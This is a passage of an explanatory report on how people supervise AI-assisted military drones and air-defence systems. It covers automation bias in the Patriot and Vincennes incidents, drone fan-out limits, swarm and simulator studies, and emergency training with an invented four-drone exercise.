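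Those percentages understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. For the public, the description made almost no difference.

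Military education may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, knew more about AI, and were better at the task. During practice they got 77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely above chance. The cadets were also answering a twelve-minute survey for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks, not making decisions under fire or after a night in a command post.

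### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, shows how these weaknesses can affect combat. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its computer can classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a person fires, while in automatic mode the computer fires unless a person stops it.

Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, an American pilot mistook a battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F-18 as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn note that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, which sends an electronic query and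 waits for a coded reply, also failed.

Patriot crews saw a symbol and a label on a radar display, not the aircraft itself. They had to decide before the supposed missile could arrive, and if the label was right, the missile might kill them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default and warned that crews would have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. Yet in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

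Patriot crews were expecting missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. In the first 30 days of combat there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Defense Science Board figures in Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*. If a computer mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real attacks. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt a missile warning, but the crews' preparation encouraged them to trust it.

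The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found a chain of human and machine failures and criticised the system's displays and software as well as the Army's approach to operating it. Critics of the training said it consisted of "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Such drills teach a crew to respond quickly and correctly to whatever the display shows, but not to question whether the display is right. Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War must have strengthened the habit of trusting it.

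John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense, which quotes him, reports that 2 of Patriot's 11 launches brought down allied aircraft. The second was the F-18, shot down after the Army had introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control. The new rules gave crews more authority over the machine but could not teach them to recognise a false missile track.

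### Aegis and the *Vincennes*

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the air defence system on US Navy warships. Like Patriot, Aegis can recommend targets for its operators to attack, or attack by itself while a sailor stands ready to stop it. But the Army treated automatic operation as normal, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when the system could do it alone. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy told sailors that the friend-or-foe equipment might well be malfunctioning.

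But distrust of the machine did not always make the Navy more cautious. The same manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come.

Three years before that manual, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

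Patriot crews in Iraq accepted a machine's mistake, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked a machine's correct information. Telling operators to trust the machine less in response to the Patriot accidents could therefore make errors like the one on the *Vincennes* more likely. Both crews needed to be able to tell, under severe stress and with hardly any time, whether the machine was right.

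The two services developed very different habits with similar machines, which is good evidence that default settings, staffing and drills shape how people use an automated weapon. The comparison does not show which service had the safer system, because it rests on a handful of accidents fifteen years apart, and Patriot in 2003 faced far more friendly air traffic than a single ship in the Gulf.

### From air defence to drones

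Like these crews, drone operators must judge a machine's identification of something they cannot see directly, but they are usually under less time pressure. A Patriot crew that holds fire may die if the missile is real. An operator whose drone is circling above a lorry can usually take another look, and often risks only losing the target by waiting. The air defence cases are a better guide to the last seconds before impact, or to attacks on enemies who are firing at friendly troops.

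A drone operator also sees the object itself on camera, rather than only a symbol. That advantage shrinks at night, at long range or when the link is jammed. The ground is also more confusing than the sky, because a town may contain hundreds of harmless vehicles for every real target, with people getting in and out of them.

The Navy's remedy of having several sailors check each track is hard to copy in an infantry company, where the whole crew may be one soldier with a few weeks' training, perhaps watching several drones. Drone software can also change much faster than a ship's combat system, so what an operator learns about the software's faults may be out of date within months.

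The Army's mistake with defaults and drills is the one drone forces could most easily repeat. A unit that judges its operators by how quickly they approve targets will teach them to approve targets quickly. This is largely true whether the weapon is a missile battery or a thousand-dollar drone.

### Two hundred recommendations

Suppose the software recommends 200 targets and 4 of them are wrong. An operator who detects half of the wrong ones lets 2 through, while one who detects three quarters lets 1 through. Preventing one wrongful attack may save a busload of people, so this improvement in checking would justify a good deal of training.

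The operator also has to judge the 196 sound recommendations. Suppose the less careful operator wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them, or about 4. If the other operator detects more errors only by being suspicious of everything, and wrongly rejects 10 per cent, or about 20, then preventing one wrongful attack means rejecting 16 more valid targets. Commanders would readily accept this if the drone can return to a rejected lorry a minute later, but much less readily if the targets are launchers about to fire on a city.

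A course should therefore be judged by both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Operators who have learned to tell a launcher from a tractor will approve fewer wrong targets without rejecting more valid ones. But if a test counts only wrongful approvals, operators who have just learned to reject more often will also appear to have improved.

Operators can still miss errors when the software improves. If it gets 4 targets in 200 wrong, an operator who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time and may go weeks without seeing a reason to check. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If an upgrade cuts the errors from 4 to 2, but the operator then catches only half of them instead of three quarters, 1 wrong target still gets through, the same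 number as before.

The West Point experiment probably exaggerates how often people reject good advice. Cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent, so people appeared to reject good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The researchers say they looked at advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals suggest they also counted cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. It is still unknown how often military operators wrongly overrule a good recommendation.

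### Faults that training can and cannot reduce

Training helps most when operators have the information and time they need but use them badly, and much less when the display hides the evidence or the attack is over before anyone can examine it. Most of the faults above have both kinds of cause.

| Fault | What training can do | What needs another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Falling attention | Teach operators to notice that they are fading and hand over | Shorter watches, more staff, alerts when the scene changes |
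| Poor awareness of the situation | Give practice in predicting the next few minutes | A wider view, a steadier link, fewer tasks at once |
| Automation bias | Expose operators to wrong recommendations and explain the usual causes | A display that shows the evidence, and enough time to check it |
| Mode confusion | Drill each setting and each automatic reaction | Fewer settings, and a display that makes the current one obvious |
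| Fading skills | Schedule regular practice by hand, including practice with failures | A division of work that leaves the operator part of the task |

The way a display shows an expert system's confidence can affect how quickly people decide. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) describes an experiment in which 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students chose among options recommended by an expert system. Some saw the system's confidence as a percentage, others as a bar, a rank or a simple "high, medium or low", and some saw no confidence information. Both groups decided fastest with the simple categories. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which percentages helped only when the options were clearly different. When the percentages were close together, people took longer than if they had seen none at all. A drone display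 that rates two vehicles at 51 and 49 per cent could therefore slow the operator down without helping. Speed is not the only concern, though, because an operator can also approve the wrong vehicle quickly.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats software that breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, doesn't show its reasoning or is easy for an enemy to fool as a design problem rather than an operator problem. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. The group wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract.

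Training cannot show an operator evidence that the display leaves out. Forces can and do change software after fielding it, but sometimes nobody treats the change as urgent. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) attributes several military accidents to the way forces buy and develop software. One example is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The patch was the lasting remedy, but a crew that knew about the fault could have restarted the computer in the meantime.

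## How many drones can one person supervise?

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of drones one person can supervise at once under stated conditions. Published figures range from two to about a hundred, mainly because the people in the studies were doing very different jobs.

### The basic estimate

The usual calculation needs two times. Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on each intervention. While one drone looks after itself, the operator can attend to others, so:

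fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can manage alone for 120 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds. The operator can attend to four other drones before the first needs help again, so one person can supervise five. Some researchers instead take the time from the start of one intervention to the start of the next on the same drone, and divide it by the interaction time. In this example, 150 seconds divided by 30 also gives five.

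The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues later corrected the estimate for waiting. A drone may have to queue behind another, or the operator may have lost track of it and not noticed that it has stopped. Their version adds the waiting time to each intervention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the operator takes 30 seconds to notice each problem, each intervention effectively lasts 60 seconds, and the fan-out falls from five drones to three.

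Even the corrected figure is an upper limit. In the first example, five drones that need 30 seconds each fill the entire 150-second cycle, so the operator has no spare time, and this works only if the drones need help one after another at even intervals. The result also depends on the task, the controls and the drones' behaviour, which is why Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to set one number for every situation.

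### When every drone needs help at once

Drones in the same area tend to need help at the same time, because jamming, a gust of wind or a software fault can affect all of them. If five drones need help at once and the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, the average wait is 60 seconds and the fifth drone waits 120. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would fly more than three kilometres in that time.

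Cutting the fleet to three, as the waiting correction suggests, does not shorten the longest wait. Each intervention now takes 60 seconds, so the third drone still waits 120. This follows from the formula, which can be rearranged as:

(fan-out − 1) × time per intervention = neglect time

If a commander assigns as many drones as the formula allows and they all fail together, the last will therefore wait for a full neglect time. It would be safer to base the limit on the longest wait the mission can tolerate. If that is 60 seconds and each intervention takes 30, the limit is three drones. A longer wait can be acceptable if the drones can safely hover or fly home in the meantime.

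Fleets also change size during a mission, for example when one operator hands drones to another. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding two drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but when the swarm grew by eight or more, people did worse than when its size stayed the same. After small reductions, people tended to keep rating their workload as high. Software can spot a missing drone, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder decisions, but it gives a commander some reason to hand over drones a few at a time.

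### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest claim comes from Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied a programme in which swarms of small drones and ground robots searched mock towns, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Their study covers its final exercise, held at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021.

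A "swarm commander" wearing a virtual-reality headset directed the vehicles using a three-dimensional model of the town. On 16 November the team had 91 physical vehicles ready, and the commander sent out 74 in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in the rest of the shift. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so they were not all in the air at once.

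One commander could supervise a swarm of a hundred despite a fan-out of five because the commander seldom dealt with vehicles one at a time. A single order could send a group to search a building. The software could choose which vehicles went, and the vehicles planned their own routes and flew home when their batteries ran low. The fan-out formula assumes separate interventions, so it does not apply to group orders, but it matters again when vehicles need individual attention.

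To measure workload, Adams and colleagues recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Software turned these into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent. (The paper prints about 3.2 per cent because it divides by the normal estimates alone.)

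Some periods were worse than that average. During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, while important visitors watched, the commander was overloaded 16.2 per cent of the time. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It happened the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. The size of the fleet was hardly the problem, because the commander was trying to give orders through a system that wasn't working.

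Later in that shift, some older drones began falling out of the sky, probably because of the wind. The commander's display was not updating, and colleagues were asking for the drones to come home. The commander could not start recalling them until the data returned, some minutes into the flight. An operator can face an emergency without seeing which drones are in trouble.

The scores are also less reliable than their precision suggests. Adams and colleagues could not track the commanders' eye movements inside the headset, so they estimated the visual part of the workload with a model, even though watching the display was much of the job. The noise meter also kept failing. A normal score means that the commander was probably coping, but it does not measure whether the decisions were good.

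Both commanders had joined the project four years earlier and had helped to build the system. Other team members supported them by swapping batteries, watching for safety hazards and looking after the network. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a team in the same DARPA programme, describes five human roles: commander, operator, health engineer, field operations officer and field support. In that team, the operator directed the swarm, not the commander. An army that used "one person, a hundred robots" as a staffing ratio would leave out most of the crew.

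### Smaller fleets in simulation

Other research finds much lower limits when each drone needs more attention. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study in which operators with extensive control tasks could work with two drones, but even experienced operators struggled with three or more in complex settings. The 2025 paper proposes software that suggests to operators what to do next.

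The researchers tested the software adviser in a simulated search for missing people. Six drones scanned a town for 20 minutes and flagged objects that might be people. The operator approved or rejected each one, dealt with faults and adjusted how the drones searched. To train the adviser, the researchers recorded people doing the task without help, then created about 1,000 variations of those recordings. The software learned from these to predict how each possible action would affect the search, and it showed the operator the three most promising actions.

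Forty people took part in the research, in two groups, and only the second group used the adviser. With its help, they found 20 per cent more targets and searched 26.2 per cent more of the area. They reported about the same workload with and without it. The gain in targets is less certain than the gain in area, because it only just passed a one-sided statistical test and would have failed a two-sided test at the usual threshold. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the adviser and 6.8 without it, but nobody tested them with more than six.

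The adviser seems to have helped partly by prompting people to do things they tended to neglect. They changed the search settings nearly seven times per mission with the adviser and about twice without it. For an armed drone, a commander would also need to know how often operators followed bad suggestions, but the study mainly measured targets found and area searched. Participants earned 15 cents for each target. Approving a tree stump as a person wastes some time in a rescue, but the same habit of approving would be far more dangerous in an attack.

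*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested larger fleets with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. The pilots used a headset that displayed a city as a miniature model, and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, for seven minutes each time. The researchers stopped the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

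Xu and colleagues first used trial runs to estimate how many drones one person could supervise, a number called the fan-out. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the average intervention took 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They call this an upper bound because delays and poor pictures would lengthen interventions in real flights. If rerouting a drone and flying it by hand each took twice as long, the same calculation would give fewer than six.

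The pilots' knowledge of the drones' condition scored 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Their knowledge of the mission's progress fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70. With ten drones, pilots still had a fair idea of how the inspection was going but were less sure which drones were in trouble. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining awareness. The upper limit of ten seems generous, because nearly all the loss of awareness about individual drones happened between five and ten.

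Bigger fleets still covered more inspection points in total, about 480 with fifteen drones compared with about 380 with ten and 200 with five. Each drone covered fewer points in the largest fleet, but this may be partly because there were only 532 points and the drones were running out of places to inspect. Pilots improved routes when they had five drones, but with fifteen they mostly let the automation run and responded to alerts. One pilot said they would be comfortable with five drones in the real world but would fly fifteen "only" in a simulator.

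### What these studies cannot show about combat

Neither simulation included an enemy who jams the link, hides or shoots back, and nobody had to supervise drones while taking cover or after a night without sleep. The DARPA trials were closer to combat conditions, with working days that averaged more than 13 hours at the site, but printed markers represented hostile fighters and civilians. Danger and fatigue would probably lower the number of drones a person can manage, but well-trained soldiers might do better than the technology workers and computer science students who made up most of Barr and colleagues' participants. The studies give no way to calculate how these opposing effects would change the limit in combat.

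Small samples are especially likely to miss rare disasters. If one pilot in ten would make a fatal mistake with ten drones, a group of six would include no such pilot 53 per cent of the time. A study like FleetScape can show that awareness tends to fall as fleets grow, but it cannot establish that a fleet size is safe.

### Supervising flight and approving force

Most of these figures concern keeping drones flying and searching. An operator who approves attacks also has to judge each target. Better autopilots lengthen neglect time, which can let one person supervise more drones in flight, but they don't shorten the time needed to tell a launcher from a lorry. Drones that search better may add to the operator's work by finding more objects to judge.

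Commanders of the DARPA vehicles did not have to study a blurred figure and decide whether it was a fighter, because the vehicles recognised coded markers by looking up each code in a table. One task came closer to requiring the care an attack does. During some shifts, a commander had to select simulated drones individually while real ones sat among people in the launch area, and a wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. That commander described feeling "red lined" when the work required continual individual choices and the software could not be trusted to make them.

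Suppose five drones each find a possible target at the same moment, and the operator needs 30 seconds to examine each one properly. If the operator is in the loop, meaning the drones can't attack without approval, the operator doesn't get to the last target for 120 seconds, and it may escape. If the operator is on the loop, and the drones attack after 60 seconds unless someone stops them, the operator has time to examine only two targets. The other three attacks go ahead without anyone having judged them, even if the operator works as fast and as carefully as anyone could.

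At 30 seconds per decision, one person can judge at most two targets a minute, no matter how many drones they supervise. Time spent on faults reduces that further. A force therefore needs one limit for flight and another for attack decisions.

### What practice can change

Practice can help operators diagnose faults faster. If it cuts the interaction time in the first example from 30 seconds to 20, the fifth drone in a simultaneous emergency waits 80 seconds instead of 120, and the fan-out rises from five to seven. But if the commander then assigns seven drones, the seventh waits 120 seconds, and the safety gained from training is lost.

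Practice can also help people choose which problems to deal with first. An operator who deals first with the drone drifting towards a village can cut that drone's wait from 120 seconds to almost nothing, although the five repairs still take 150 seconds in total. Drills with several simultaneous failures can teach operators to set these priorities and to judge when to recall a whole group instead of trying to save each drone.

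Supervisors will still need such practice even where drones require little routine attention. *HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Belgian military project in which an expert pilot would oversee several drones and step in only when necessary, particularly during critical manoeuvres or malfunctions. The planners want easier controls so that operators need less extensive training, but they still expect to train them.

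One person can't examine two doubtful targets at the same time, even with practice. When the workload is too high for training to help, the supervisor needs fewer drones, more time or another person. In the last DARPA shift, two commanders divided the town between them, with 140 physical vehicles in the launch area. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of one commander, who never reached overload, though network failures kept many of the vehicles on the ground.

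## What does training for emergencies look like?

Even a supervisor with few enough drones to watch properly needs to know what to do when one goes wrong. Armed forces prepare people for this through contingency training, in which they practise recognising and handling failures, enemy interference and unexpected events. The Department of Defense requires the American services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities and procedures. The services must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes with it.

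The department's glossary defines failure as an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function. A fault that the operator wrongly perceives therefore counts, and it can do harm if the operator responds by cutting the motors of a healthy drone. The glossary also lists causes of failure, which trainers can group by the part of the supervisor's job that each makes hardest.

| Task | Causes that make it hard | Why |
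|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spoofing (false signals), decoys, human error | The display can look perfectly normal |
| Diagnose | Jamming, malfunctions, faulty interaction between human and machine | Different causes can produce the same frozen picture or unexpected turn |
| Limit harm | Degraded communications | The supervisor may be unable to command the drone and can only protect whatever is near it |
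| Take over or abort | Unanticipated situations on the battlefield | The drone may be working well on a plan that no longer makes sense |
| Report | Software coding errors, cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain | Other drones may have the same fault, and the supervisor can't repair it |

Most emergencies involve several of these tasks, and not always in this order. If a drone is losing height over a crowded market, the supervisor should steer it away first and look for the cause later.

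### Lost links and false positions

Civil aviation provides a detailed example of emergency training. *Advancements in Remote Ground Control Station Operator Pilot in Command Training Program*, by Revesz, Unverricht and colleagues, describes a NASA course for people who fly small drones that are too far away to see. Each trainee controls only one unarmed drone, but the job is largely supervision because the drone follows its route, avoids traffic and chooses emergency landing sites by itself.

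NASA's drones have two data links, one through a workstation and one through a tablet on the mobile phone network. A trainee who loses one link is supposed to switch to the backup and, after 15 seconds, order the drone home. Trainees should practise deciding when to stop trying to restore the connection. Without a rule, an operator can easily spend a minute on it because the link seems about to come back. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 400 metres in 15 seconds and nearly 1.7 kilometres in a minute.

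In another scenario, both links fail and a second aircraft approaches while the drone is flying itself home. The trainee can no longer command the drone and can follow it only on a separate airspace display, but can still tell everyone else where it is and what it is doing. The supervisor of an armed drone would also need to know whether it will continue an attack on a target already marked. Nobody can change that setting once the links have failed, so crews should practise checking it before launch.

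A failure in position data can be harder to notice. In the NASA scenario, the drone loses its GPS signal and begins a slow automatic descent, but the wind may carry it towards the edge of the permitted area. The trainee has to find its real position from radar and a small transmitter on the drone, and the likely mistake is to keep trusting the position shown on the map. The trainee then has to decide whether to let the drone land or cut the motors and let it fall.

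Spoofing makes that mistake harder to avoid. A drone that loses GPS usually produces a warning, while one that receives false signals may keep showing a plausible position. An infantry operator with no radar can compare the camera picture with the map. If the map puts the drone over a river and the camera shows a car park, the operator should stop relying on any target location the drone reports. A course that practises only the loss of GPS would not train operators to make this comparison.

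### Doubtful targets and civilians

Armed drones create emergencies that civilian courses have no reason to cover. For example, the software might label a vehicle a missile launcher when trees hide half of it. The operator has to decide whether to approve the attack, refuse it or look again. The common error to guard against is assuming the label is correct and searching the image for details that support it. An operator who does this may take a long shape on the roof for a launch tube when it could just as easily be a ladder.

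Trainees can practise on recorded pictures where the software's answer is sometimes right, sometimes wrong and sometimes impossible to check. The cases that can't be checked matter because many tests offer only two answers. The law of war requires feasible steps to verify a target, so a course should give credit to a trainee who says "I can't tell" and asks for another view.

Civilians entering the area create a different problem, because the target may be valid and the attack already approved. The trainee has to decide whether to break off the attack and know how late that is still possible. A drone 500 metres from its target, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, will arrive in 18 seconds. If the operator takes six seconds to recognise a school bus and the command takes two more to reach the drone, ten seconds remain. From 200 metres, the drone would reach the target in about seven seconds,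 before the command arrived.

Crews should learn the last point at which an abort works for their particular weapon, and watch the area around the target most carefully just before that point. They also need to agree in advance where the drone will go after an abort, since an armed drone that turns away from one group of people could fly over another. Instructors should look for operators who treat the commander's approval as final, because the operator may be the only person who can see that something has changed.

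### Unexpected behaviour and handovers

NASA's trainees practise judging whether a drone that does something surprising is malfunctioning or working as designed. Revesz and colleagues describe the aim as to "trust, but verify". In one scenario, another aircraft approaches and the drone climbs or descends to avoid it. The trainee must judge whether the manoeuvre is enough or whether to take control. A harder version takes place near the boundary of the permitted area, where the software has to avoid the aircraft without leaving the area.

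Operators can take control too early and cancel a manoeuvre that was working, or wait to see what the drone is doing and run out of time. Revesz and colleagues saw a similar split among their trainees. Some who had flown often and recently were overconfident, rushed through procedures, skipped steps, and had a superficial or incorrect understanding of some systems. The least confident responded late and said little to the rest of the crew.

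Handover to another operator becomes an emergency only if it goes badly, but it often happens when someone is tired, overloaded or losing a link. The incoming operator has to decide whether to accept control yet. Two people can each believe the other has the drone, or the outgoing operator can pass on its position but forget to mention that it is in a different mode. In a simple exercise, the incoming operator repeats back who is in control, each drone's mode, any marked target and any unresolved fault before accepting. The instructor can leave one item out of the outgoing operator's notes and see whether the incoming operator asks about it.

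### How an instructor builds a session

A session usually needs a briefing, a period of normal operation, at least one unannounced fault and a debriefing. The briefing should tell the trainee everything a real crew would know, including the mission, the limits, the drone's automatic reactions and the people to call. It should not reveal what will fail or when.

Trainees practise normal operation next, because they can't recognise a fault if they have never seen a drone work properly. NASA's trainees had two and a half hours of instruction and simulated flight without emergencies before facing nine faults in random order. The instructor decided when each fault began, and an engineer at another workstation triggered it.

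An exercise becomes much harder when a second fault occurs while the trainee is still dealing with the first. Many of the mistakes in multi-drone work come from neglecting one problem while solving another, and exercises that present faults one at a time never reveal them. The instructor has to choose the combination carefully, because if no supervisor could have handled both faults in the time available, the exercise shows only that the crew is too small.

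NASA trainees who mishandled a fault went over it with the instructor and tried again. Nobody had to repeat any scenario more than once, and all five qualified. These results are encouraging, but the instructors judged for themselves who was ready, and there was no comparison group. Revesz and colleagues call for objective measures and controlled trials.

Instructors found that trainees absorbed much less after about four hours, and that some had to relearn earlier material after a gap of two or three weeks between sessions. If a force teaches emergencies in one long day, months before deployment, trainees will probably forget much of the material.

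Debriefings work better when they use recordings instead of relying on trainees' memory, because trainees can't remember missing something they never noticed. To evaluate its course, NASA recorded trainees' eye movements, mouse clicks and voices as they described their thoughts aloud. Suppose a recording shows that an operator looked at a frozen symbol after 10 seconds but did nothing for another 40. The operator saw the problem but didn't understand it, so more practice at scanning the screen would be the wrong remedy.

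Many drone simulators can't support this kind of debriefing. In *Quantitative Assessment of Drone Pilot Performance*, Doroftei, De Cubber and colleagues (2024) compared five well-known simulators and found that none recorded how the pilot performed. Their own simulator, which they used to train Belgian military pilots, records more than 65 flight parameters and the quality of the video the pilot obtains. They point out that the usual method of scoring pilots, by how far they stray from an ideal path, makes little sense on a search, where no ideal path exists. It also makes little sense for scoring a decision about a target. For that, the instructor has to compare what the trainee decided with what was really in the field.

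### The SIM Factor and ITWL project

Simulator training for drones has often involved little more than take-offs, landings and set patterns, according to *Assessing Human Factors for Drone Operations in a Simulation Environment*. That is changing. Military Times' *As the US Army adds drones to formations* (2026) describes soldiers at Fort Stewart, Georgia, practising on simulators with poor video and drones they can no longer see. A commercial simulator covered by Janes can imitate a hostile electronic environment and worsen the picture as the drone flies further away.

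SIM Factor, a company, and Poland's Air Force Institute of Technology (ITWL) are developing a training system aimed more directly at surprises. Instructors will choose the terrain and weather, then introduce an unexpected event during the exercise. Halldale's *Training Drone Operators to Handle the Unexpected*, published on 24 November 2026, puts the budget at 11.38 million złoty, including 6.28 million from the European Union. The intended users are armed forces, police, border guards, fire and rescue services, and businesses.

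These are the developers' plans. The project began in October 2026 and runs until March 2029, so nobody can yet say whether the system improves decisions. Halldale doesn't say what counts as an "unexpected event", which could be anything from a gust of wind to a false target. A system for so many kinds of customer may concentrate on problems they all share, such as bad weather, and offer little help with deciding whether to approve an attack.

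Giving the instructor control of the exercise would still be an improvement if it works. NASA's simulator was so complicated that an engineer had to be present at every session, and Revesz and colleagues wanted a version that instructors could start, stop and change by themselves. An instructor with that control can respond to the trainee, for instance by delaying the second fault until the trainee is absorbed in the first.

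Another Polish developer working on this, besides SIM Factor and ITWL, is the games company The Farm 51 Group. Altair's *Symulator WE dla bsl* (2025) reports that it won more than 2.1 million złoty in funding to simulate drones under jamming. The company plans to use the results in both computer games and professional training simulators, which might spread the cost but could also favour convincing effects over accurate ones.

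### A rehearsal with four drones

This invented exercise takes place in a simulator. One supervisor has four drones searching farmland for missile launchers. Each drone can recommend a target, but it can't attack until the supervisor approves. The commander has authorized the supervisor to approve an attack only if the video shows a launcher and no civilians are nearby. A drone that loses its link circles for 60 seconds and then flies home without attacking. Real launchers drive away two minutes after a drone finds them, so a supervisor who hesitates may lose the target.

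The supervisor knows all of this from the briefing. The instructor alone knows the timeline.

| Minute | What happens | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | All four drones search normally | Check each one's position, battery and mode in turn |
| 6:00 | Drone 1 recommends a launcher, and the video agrees | Check for civilians and approve, with a second look if there is time |
| 12:00 | Drone 2 loses its link. Its symbol stays on the map but stops moving | Try the backup link once, tell the commander, and keep the other drones away from its route home |
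| 13:00 | Drone 2 turns for home, unseen by the supervisor | Work out when it should arrive and warn the landing site |
| 13:10 | Drone 3 recommends a launcher, but the video shows a lorry loaded with pipes and two people beside it | Refuse, or wait and send drone 4 for another view |
| 14:30 | Drone 4, if sent, shows the people unloading the pipes | Refuse, and report the recognition error |
| 17:00 | Drone 2's link returns | Check its position, battery and mode before giving it a new task |
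| 18:00 | Drone 4 recommends a launcher, and the video agrees | Check for civilians and approve, with a second look if there is time |
| 20:00 | The instructor ends the exercise | Describe the state of all four drones, as if handing them over |

The false recommendation arrives 70 seconds after the link fails because the supervisor will probably be busy with drone 2 by then. Someone still trying to reconnect may approve the lorry just to clear the message. Ignoring the message would do no harm here, since the drone waits for approval, but the instructor should not count it as a success, because if the lorry had been a launcher, it would have driven away.

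Reporting the software's error matters even when the operator has correctly refused to act on it. If the software has mistaken pipes for a launcher, it may make the same mistake for every other crew using it that day.

The recommendation at minute 18 tests whether the supervisor has become too suspicious, because after a false alarm they may be tempted to refuse whatever the software suggests next. In its definition of failure, the Department of Defense warns against reducing risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets".

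The instructor can score the exercise with four measures:

- **Time to notice** runs from minute 12:00 until the supervisor mentions the lost link or acts on it. NASA's 15-second rule provides a reasonable target.
- **Correct aborts** are wrong recommendations that the supervisor refuses, or wrongful attacks that the supervisor calls off.
- **Wrongful approvals** are attacks that the supervisor approves against the wrong object or against the commander's conditions.
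- **Needless aborts** are sound attacks that the supervisor refuses or calls off. Recalling all four drones because one has lost its link belongs here too.

A second look at a real launcher doesn't count as an abort unless the launcher gets away.

Suppose one trainee notices the lost link after 8 seconds, then spends almost two minutes trying to restore it and approves the attack on the lorry. Another takes 25 seconds to notice and correctly refuses the attack on the lorry, but also refuses the one on the launcher at minute 18. Reaction time alone would rank the first trainee higher. From the recordings, the instructor would see that the first trainee needs to work on when to leave a problem alone, and the second on recognising launchers.

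A single run is weak evidence of how reliable either of them is. A supervisor who tends to approve one wrong recommendation in five has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting this one. The chance of rejecting all ten in ten different exercises, each with one wrong recommendation, is about 11 per cent. The exercises have to vary. In some, the odd-looking vehicle should turn out to be a launcher under a net, so that nobody can pass by refusing every recommendation that follows a lost link.

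### Practising with software that fails

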